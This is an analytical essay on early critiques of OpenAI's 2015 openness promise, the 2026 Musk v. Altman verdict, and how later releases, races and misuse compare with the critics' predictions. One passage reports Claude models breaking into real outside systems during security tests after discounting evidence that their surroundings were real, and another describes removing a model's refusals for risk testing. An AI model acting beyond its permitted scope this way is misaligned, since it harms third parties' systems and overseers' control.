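Two less prominent critics read the launch very differently. Rob May wrote in *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (2015), a blog post from two weeks after the launch, that OpenAI's purpose was to do "top notch AI research and open source it". Patrick Lin, the philosopher who asked who would define a good outcome, quoted only OpenAI's language about benefits. He didn't mention code in his remarks, which also appear in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (2015).

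| Critic | Date | Words the critic relied on | What the critic took OpenAI to intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Lawrence | 14 December 2015 | His own summary, a plan to publish code and papers | Publishing research and releasing code |
| Patrick Lin | 15 December 2015 | "a good outcome for all"; "benefit humanity as a whole" | Sharing the benefits |
| Scott Alexander | 17 December 2015 | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible"; "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone" | Releasing findings and code, even for a superhuman AI |
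| Rob May | 26 December 2015 | No quotation | Giving anybody the most advanced AI technology |
| Demis Hassabis | 2 January 2016 | Interviews in which the founders praised open-sourcing | Releasing code as a route to safety |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | March and August 2016 | Karpathy's "We are not obligated to share everything"; the launch announcement | Sharing, with exceptions |
| Nick Bostrom | April 2016 | OpenAI's brand; Musk's "empower as many people as possible" | Spreading AI to prevent a monopoly, by no stated policy |
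| Benjamin Hoffman | April 2017 | No quotation; he refers to OpenAI "sharing their results" | Publishing research that competitors could use |

### Agreement about code, but not about limits

Most of these critics expected OpenAI to release findings, code or both. None of them suggested that it might keep its research secret and share only the benefits, although OpenAI's leaders later explained the name in a way that allowed this. Lin came closest, but he was giving a journalist a short comment about who decides what is good, so the fact that he didn't mention code is weak evidence of what he expected.

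On Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes the announcement in a way that makes the broad reading look more natural. He gives OpenAI's aim as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", then an ellipsis, then "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The ellipsis joins separate statements about OpenAI's goal and about how widely people should have AI, so readers can't see that OpenAI might pursue the goal without the wide distribution. Alexander was probably saving space, since the interview he quotes next is plainly about giving people the technology. He also writes of making "AI findings open source", which conflates publishing research with releasing code.

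Even so, in the final section of his essay he hoped that OpenAI's leaders "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". If he had taken Altman's "anything" quite literally, he would have seen little for such a process to decide, so he must have thought that exceptions, or at least delays, were still possible. He cited no evidence that OpenAI had such a process.

The words "too quickly" also concern timing, which Altman had left open when he told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. A laboratory that spent five years making a superhuman AI safe before releasing it would still have kept his promise. It would also have avoided much of Alexander's objection, because Dr. Amoral wins by running the program while Dr. Good is still testing it. Alexander assumed prompt release, as most people would on hearing "open source", but the founders had not promised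 it.

Bostrom's paper doesn't support the critics who cite it as proof that OpenAI had promised to publish everything. His remark that OpenAI had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity" ends a paragraph about what Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had already published or released. For OpenAI, which was about four months old, he mentions only the brand. He quotes Musk only to illustrate a motive and doesn't infer from the quote how much OpenAI would release.

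Rob May had the most extreme reading of the promise. He thought that if solving AI took someone in the top 1% of intelligence, that person was more likely to be wise about safety than "everyone in the top 20% of IQs". Research papers alone wouldn't let that many more people work with advanced AI, so he seems to have imagined OpenAI handing out technology that was nearly ready to use. He believed OpenAI's promise but doubted the reason given for it. He wrote that Musk and Altman had no major stake in Google or Facebook and were using OpenAI to weaken those companies and get a share of whatever came next. His only evidence was a comparison with his own blog, which he used to find AI companies to invest in.

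### One interview and many readers

Much of the critics' understanding of the promise goes back to Levy's interview with Altman and Musk. Alexander and Bostrom both quoted it, though Alexander relied mainly on Altman's answers and Bostrom on one of Musk's. Rob May quoted nobody, but his account of OpenAI's reasoning, in which a "plethora of AIs" balances out any bad one, closely matches what Altman told Levy. Hassabis complained about interviews in general. Hoffman referred his readers to Alexander and Bostrom.

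These critiques are therefore little better evidence of what OpenAI promised than the interview itself. If Altman spoke carelessly to Levy, everyone who relied on his answers repeated the same mistake, so the number of critics doesn't strengthen the evidence.

The critiques are better evidence of how people understood the promise, since several readers with different backgrounds saw much the same words and concluded that OpenAI would give away its technology. But they did not all reach this conclusion independently, because the later critics had read the earlier ones. When Krakovna reviewed the debate in August 2016, she listed the OpenAI announcement alongside Alexander's essay, a response to it and Bostrom's paper. By then, a newcomer could easily have read Alexander's account of the policy before OpenAI's own.

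Lawrence's summary, that OpenAI planned to publish code and papers, doesn't depend on Levy's interview, because the announcement itself encouraged researchers to share "papers, blog posts, or code". The much bolder expectation, that OpenAI would release even a superhuman AI, depends on Altman's answer to Levy, which is the only direct statement of it from the launch.

### Who gained from a strong reading?

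Alexander's parable attacks a bolder policy than the one OpenAI had stated, as critics have reason to do. In the parable, the elites send bomb-making instructions to every household in the world, whereas OpenAI had said it would encourage researchers to publish. Altman's promise of availability accounts for part of the difference, but it didn't extend to delivering anything to people who never asked. To his credit, Alexander printed the founders' answers at length, so his readers could compare them with the parable. Those quotations are the more reliable record of OpenAI's policy.

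Hassabis had a more obvious interest. He ran DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders most feared, and it would have benefited if people came to see open-sourcing as reckless. But he was writing privately to Musk, who already knew OpenAI's plans and would have noticed if Hassabis misdescribed them. The email is good evidence that a well-informed rival took the interviews seriously, but weaker evidence that he was right about what they meant.

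A similar question arises about Bostrom, who thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's two other founders for comments. He also thanked Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by 2017, when he replied to Hoffman. The acknowledgements don't show who influenced which passage, but Bostrom wrote so little about OpenAI's policy that a rival would have had little opportunity to distort his account of it.

Supporters of open AI also gained from reading the promise as a commitment to give everything away. Hibbard and his colleagues cited OpenAI in their petition as a recent example of the approach they wanted, and its $1 billion in pledges made that approach look practical. In his reply to Alexander, Hibbard defended open-source AI in general. An OpenAI that gave everything away was useful to Alexander as a warning and to Hibbard as a model, so their agreement about its policy is weaker evidence than agreement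 between opponents usually is.

### What could a reader in 2016 expect?

A reader who knew only the announcement and the interview could reasonably expect OpenAI to publish most of its research, and much of its code, for the next few years. The founders had said they would encourage publishing, and OpenAI would have had trouble hiring talented researchers without allowing it.

It was less reasonable to expect the same treatment for a superhuman AI, even though Altman, a co-chair, had promised it. OpenAI was only a few days old when he did so, and nobody knew how to build such a machine. Circumstances, leaders and opinions could all change before one was built. Readers who looked further could also have found Karpathy's remark that OpenAI need not share everything, and Brockman's that safety would come first. By the end of April, Bostrom had explained why nobody should rely on a policy of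 openness that its maker can reverse.

It could still be sensible for the critics to take Altman at his word and object to the plan, even if it would probably never go ahead. Suppose a reader thought there was only a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would release a superhuman AI. If Alexander was right about the consequences, that was still an alarming chance, and complaining early was the easiest way to reduce it.

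How people understood the promise is a separate question from what OpenAI was bound to do. People who had only read an interview had given OpenAI nothing in return for its promise and had no obvious way to enforce it. The certificate of incorporation was more formal, but it committed OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable". A donor might have a stronger claim, depending on what the founders had said when they accepted the money.

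Musk was such a donor, but he was also a co-chair who knew far more than the public. Altman had told him in June 2015 that they would need to keep discussing what to open-source, and Musk had agreed. An ordinary reader who felt misled about openness in 2016 would have had a better excuse than Musk, but almost no chance of taking the complaint to court.

### Open source in *Musk v. Altman*

According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to open-source its large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He treated this commitment as part of a "founding agreement". OpenAI replied that no such formal agreement existed.

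When the trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, the dispute was mainly about money. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million, and he accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donations for the charitable purpose they were given for. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explained that the court had to decide whether the two men's communications with Musk had created such a trust. That question depended much more on what the founders had told one another than on what bloggers and philosophers had understood in 2016.

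Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety and instead "enriched investors and insiders", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, answered that Musk had given his money without conditions.

OpenAI's lawyers also used Musk's conduct against him. Eddy asked the jurors why Musk had not set up his own AI company, xAI, as a non-profit, open-source company if he really believed that AGI belonged in one. "He launched it as a for-profit," she said, as quoted in KTVU's *Live updates*. While questioning Musk earlier, her colleague William Savitt had asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of Grok, its AI model, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*,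 a live blog of the trial. Musk replied, "No, but it will."

This is a fair test of whether Musk cared about open source but a poor test of what OpenAI had promised, because someone can break a principle in 2023 and still have received a promise based on it in 2015. Savitt had better evidence in the emails, where Musk had replied "yup" to the suggestion that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced. Savitt confronted him with that reply, which is at least some evidence that Musk accepted limits on openness within a month of the launch.

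KTVU also reported that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source wording, because openness would speed up competitors. The sentence is rather garbled, and it isn't clear whether 2022, the year it mentions, is when the certificate was amended or when Altman made a remark. If OpenAI did remove the wording, somebody there presumably thought it still committed OpenAI to something, despite "seek to" and "when applicable". The reported reason also resembles Alexander's case for secrecy. He wanted a careful laboratory to keep its lead so that it had time for safety work, but a company can want the same lead for profit.

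Another document from the case shows how flexible OpenAI's use of openness had become. Willison (2026) quotes an email of 1 October 2022 in which Altman told the board he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, with about the same capability as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He wanted to do it before Stability, a rival, or anyone else did, and thought this would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

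Rob May suspected in 2015 that the founders would use open source against competitors. Altman's email fits that suspicion, but May expected the targets to be Google and Facebook, while Altman was writing about smaller newcomers. The email is also weak evidence of what anyone intended at the launch, because it was written seven years later.

### A verdict about dates

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May, and less than two hours later the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, announced that she had its verdict. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was formally hers, but she adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She also dismissed his claim against Microsoft.

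The American Bazaar gives the deadlines as 5 August 2021 for the first count, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of came before those dates. The first deadline is exactly three years before he filed the federal case, which matches the three-year limit for breach of a charitable trust.

Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to resolve this dispute before the trial because it was about facts.

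The two sides described the result differently. Savitt called it "a substantive one" and not a technicality, while Molo stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Savitt was right that the jury had decided a real question of fact, but that question was about timing. The jurors stopped after the limitation questions, so they never decided whether OpenAI had promised Musk to open-source its work or had broken such a promise.

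Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him saying that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports only that he had announced he would appeal, though its headline suggests he had already done so. Gonzalez Rogers indicated that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

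The early critiques came into the case only indirectly. Hassabis's email linking to Alexander's essay was part of the chain that ended in Musk's "yup", and OpenAI's lawyer used that reply. Michigan Public and KTVU mention neither Alexander nor Bostrom in their accounts of the closing arguments. Musk's side could have offered the critiques as evidence that informed people had expected open source from the beginning, but OpenAI could have answered that Musk was much better informed than those people. Gonzalez Rogers had also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, which left little room for two works largely about how openness might lead to human extinction.

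## Did later events bear out the critics' predictions?

Few critics made predictions that readers can now simply mark right or wrong. Most argued that certain harms would follow if OpenAI gave away powerful AI. OpenAI then stopped giving away its best work, so its own history can't show whether those harms would have occurred. But other companies did release powerful models, and some of the critics' predictions didn't depend on OpenAI's policy.

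| Prediction | Who raised it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would reverse its openness | Bostrom warned that a laboratory could; Sutskever privately expected it | OpenAI still publishing its most capable systems |
| Competition would become too close for a leader to pause | Alexander, Bostrom, Hoffman | A leader stopping for a long time of its own accord |
| Computing power would matter more as ideas spread | Bostrom | Developers with little hardware matching those with a lot |
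| Careless or hostile people would exploit released systems | Alexander, Krakovna | Years of releases without serious harm |
| AI would advance in a hard takeoff | Alexander, as a serious possibility | Years of gradual gains |

### How OpenAI closed, and partly reopened

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards, much as Bostrom had recommended. Sutskever had told his colleagues in January 2016 to expect less openness. Willison compared versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in 2018 it also cut a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Bostrom's objection to publishing code doesn't explain that cut, because he generally welcomed openness about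 a laboratory's goals and had mixed views on openness about its capabilities.

OpenAI first put the Charter into practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller model. It withheld the data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the numerical parameters a network learns in training, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Alexander had considered this kind of misuse the wrong thing to worry about.

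The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that if other laboratories copied OpenAI's secrecy, the field might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". It also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means publishing a flaw once somebody has had time to fix it, but OpenAI had given no date for publishing GPT-2.

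OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, finishing with the full model in November 2019. By then a Cornell survey had found that people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the largest version already public. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but said OpenAI had learned from it to release systems gradually.

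OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 in March 2023 but kept nearly everything else about the model secret. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* that Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm.

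Sutskever also told The Verge, in an interview that Boucher quotes, "Flat out, we were wrong" to have been so open. He predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His admission is odd, given his 2016 email.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reports that on January 31, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He wanted a different open-source strategy, but said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. According to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), he also admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

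In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said the models would speed up research, help organisations that couldn't afford proprietary models, and spread open models "created in the US". On reasoning tests, gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models. OpenAI described the training data only in general terms, so the release fell short of openness in Bostrom's sense.

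OpenAI has kept its later flagship models closed. On 1 September 2026, it judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra the start of the "AGI era". In 2015, Altman told Levy that even a superhuman system would be open source. By 2026, he promised to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", which OpenAI can do by selling access.

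The critics were right that OpenAI would become less open, but safety was only part of the reason. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 mainly to stop commercial rivals from copying it, and competition probably also helped persuade it to release gpt-oss. The secrecy about GPT-4 fits Bostrom's warning that a laboratory free to stop sharing its work may do so once it has something worth monopolising.

### Could a leader still pause?

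OpenAI had acknowledged the danger of a race in its Charter. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Alexander called this clause "a great start" in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, but asked who would decide whether a rival was close enough or safe enough. If OpenAI was right that the AGI era began in September 2026, its strongest rivals were probably within two years of AGI in 2025. OpenAI kept competing with them, but the clause allows it to answer that no rival was clearly going to get there first, or that none met its standard of safety.

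Alexander's larger complaint in that essay was that OpenAI promised to be careful later while speeding up AI now. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave well once climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by speeding up progress, which leaves less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. Within a year, forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. That would cut the time for safety research from twenty years to eight, though Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

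Alexander also set out what he guessed was OpenAI's best defence. On this argument, a careful laboratory should build a lead now and use it later, when there are dangerous systems to study, because two extra years with weak chatbots would teach researchers much less. This is close to what he had wanted Dr. Good to do in 2015. By 2023 he doubted that it could work, because nobody had kept a lead and the research had "just moved everyone forward together". Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, and small start-ups had matched its image generator.

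This observation also weakens his earlier case for secrecy, because if rivals catch up within months anyway, a laboratory that publishes loses less of its lead than he had thought.

Leading developers have still delayed some releases. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that the company spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making it safer and easier to use. Bostrom's hypothetical leader also needed six months, though OpenAI spent some of that time improving a product. In June 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 because the US government was worried about misuse, and released it the following month. ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) adds that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after an export-control order of 12 June. The 2026 cases show that a government can make leading developers stop, which is different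 from developers choosing to stop.

Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI is slowing down voluntarily. In a TIME interview, covered in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, he also admitted that the company had "some missteps" and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Because of those problems, OpenAI's slowdown isn't a good test of whether a company with a comfortable lead would stop.

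On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, was easy to game.

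The critics could fairly cite this proposal as support for their view, since a company that felt able to stop alone would have less need of its rivals' agreement. If the critics thought that rivals would never discuss stopping, they were too pessimistic. No delay so far has come close to the years of testing that Alexander wanted.

### Computing power and the open models

Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, who was ahead would depend more on hardware. China offers a rough test. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Yet the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months, Sebastian Raschka calculated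 from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six.

So hardware matters less than Bostrom's reasoning might suggest, but these figures exaggerate the point. They compare two data centres rather than two countries, and Chinese companies have rented American chips abroad. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Raschka also compared only public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones.

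Chinese companies may also have learned from the closed models themselves. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. The early critics had worried about laboratories publishing papers and code, and hadn't considered that a rival might learn a good deal from a closed model by asking it questions.

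Open weights also complicate Hibbard's argument that the cost of hardware would keep powerful AI away from most careless people. The developer has already done the expensive training, so users need only enough hardware to run the model. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

Large developers still have an advantage because they can run many more copies of a model, and run them faster. OpenAI has designed its own chip for running models and reported tests of it on gpt-oss-120b in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Hardware no longer prevents people from having a released model, but it still limits what they can do with it.

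### Who has misused AI?

Tests show that people can adapt open models for harmful purposes. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on selected text, and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. They did not show that any extremists had used the model this way.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using specialised data on biology and cybersecurity. Even these copies fell short of what it calls High capability. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model nearly matched the altered copy on most of its biology tests, and concluded that the release would add little danger.

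This reasoning is sensible for any single release. But when every developer uses it, each can say that others have already released something nearly as dangerous, and its own release then adds to the next developer's excuse. The developer most willing to take risks sets the standard for the rest, which is a milder version of Alexander's fear that the most careless person would set the pace.

People have also done harm with both open and closed models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, to make sexual images of children. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with military ties had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military use. In the best-known case involving a closed model, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese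 state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them.

Counting such cases wouldn't show which kind of model is more dangerous. Anthropic discovered the attacks because it could see how its customers used Claude, and it could then ban the attackers. Nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy, so misuse of open models is more likely to go unreported.

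Closed models have also been more capable than open-weight models, which makes them more useful to hackers. Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models lagged further in cybersecurity than Raschka's general figure. If that lag holds, they will match Astra's September 2026 capabilities by about March or April 2027, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra will have given defenders roughly half a year to prepare.

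Alexander feared accidents more than criminals, and the most relevant accidents so far involved closed models under test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

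These cases support Alexander's view that powerful AI is hard to control. They involved closed models, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent such accidents. No release of an open model has yet caused anything like the catastrophe in his parable.

### The Riemann hypothesis without the leap

In Alexander's current example of a hard takeoff on Slate Star Codex, a cow-level AI proves the Riemann hypothesis within a month. AI has since proved the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November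 2026).

AI progress took much longer than a month. In 2019, GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). That fourteen-month gain was very fast, but people could watch it happen, and the models of July 2025 could already do a good deal of mathematics.

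OpenAI more or less tried Alexander's idea of adding a zero to the number of neurons when it built GPT-2, which had over ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor. GPT-2 wrote far better but was nowhere near human level. Alexander was right that scale would matter a great deal, but as his commenter Gbdub suspected, one more zero did not produce something godlike.

AI has also turned out to be more uneven than Alexander's single scale from nematodes to humans suggests. It can help settle a problem from 1859 and still struggle to pick out the key findings of a study. Three days before Alpöge released the proof, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

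So far, this looks like a slow takeoff. Developers have had time to test each generation of models, though Alexander complained in 2023 that they weren't using that time. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had arrived within four months of each other, and he thought nobody had adapted to any of them.

A sudden jump could still come later, once AI can do most AI research. In April 2025, Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, presented a month-by-month scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027 (Metacast, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Years of steady progress are a reason to think a hard takeoff is less likely than Alexander thought in 2015, but his argument against openness requires only a modest chance of one.

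Steady progress may help prevent a sudden jump in AI ability. In his 2023 essay, Alexander describes an argument that if researchers find the easy improvements early, AI can later advance only as fast as companies build bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If researchers hold back, a moderately clever AI might find those improvements itself and improve suddenly. Publishing early research would then make a hard takeoff less likely, the opposite of what Alexander feared in 2015. He was sceptical of the argument because it requires companies and governments to behave well later.

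### What caused the race?

The race the critics feared happened, but that doesn't show that openness caused it. In 2023 Alexander blamed OpenAI's founding for ruining a plan to let DeepMind proceed slowly. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, his later blog, thought he exaggerated. One asked who had supposedly been trying to avoid a race, and said it certainly wasn't Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia. Another doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, and thought the biggest recent escalation was Microsoft taunting Google for publicity and profit.

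Published research clearly helped more companies to compete. The most important example came from Google rather than OpenAI. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI used it to overtake Google in language models, the kind of catching up that Bostrom expected from openness. Rivals kept producing comparable models after OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its best ones, so publication can't have been essential to competing by then.

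Commercial demand explains the size of the race better than published research does. OpenAI launched with $1 billion in pledges. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together made about $410 billion in capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), much of it in data centres for AI. They invested on that scale because they expected customers, and ChatGPT had shown them that those customers existed.

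ChatGPT is also the best evidence that OpenAI's existence mattered. A commenter on Akash's repost of Alexander's essay called ChatGPT "a very compelling proof-of-concept to pour money into AI", and mentioned a Peking University professor who had just urged China to commit fully to beating the United States to AGI. Google had announced a conversational model in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have discovered the same demand, perhaps a year or two later.

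OpenAI sped up the race most by releasing a closed product, seven years after critics had warned about what it might give away. This is closer to Hoffman's objection in 2017, that a credible rival would make DeepMind hurry regardless of what the rival published, than to Alexander's earlier fear that plans would be posted online. But Hoffman was thinking about rival laboratories rather than customers.
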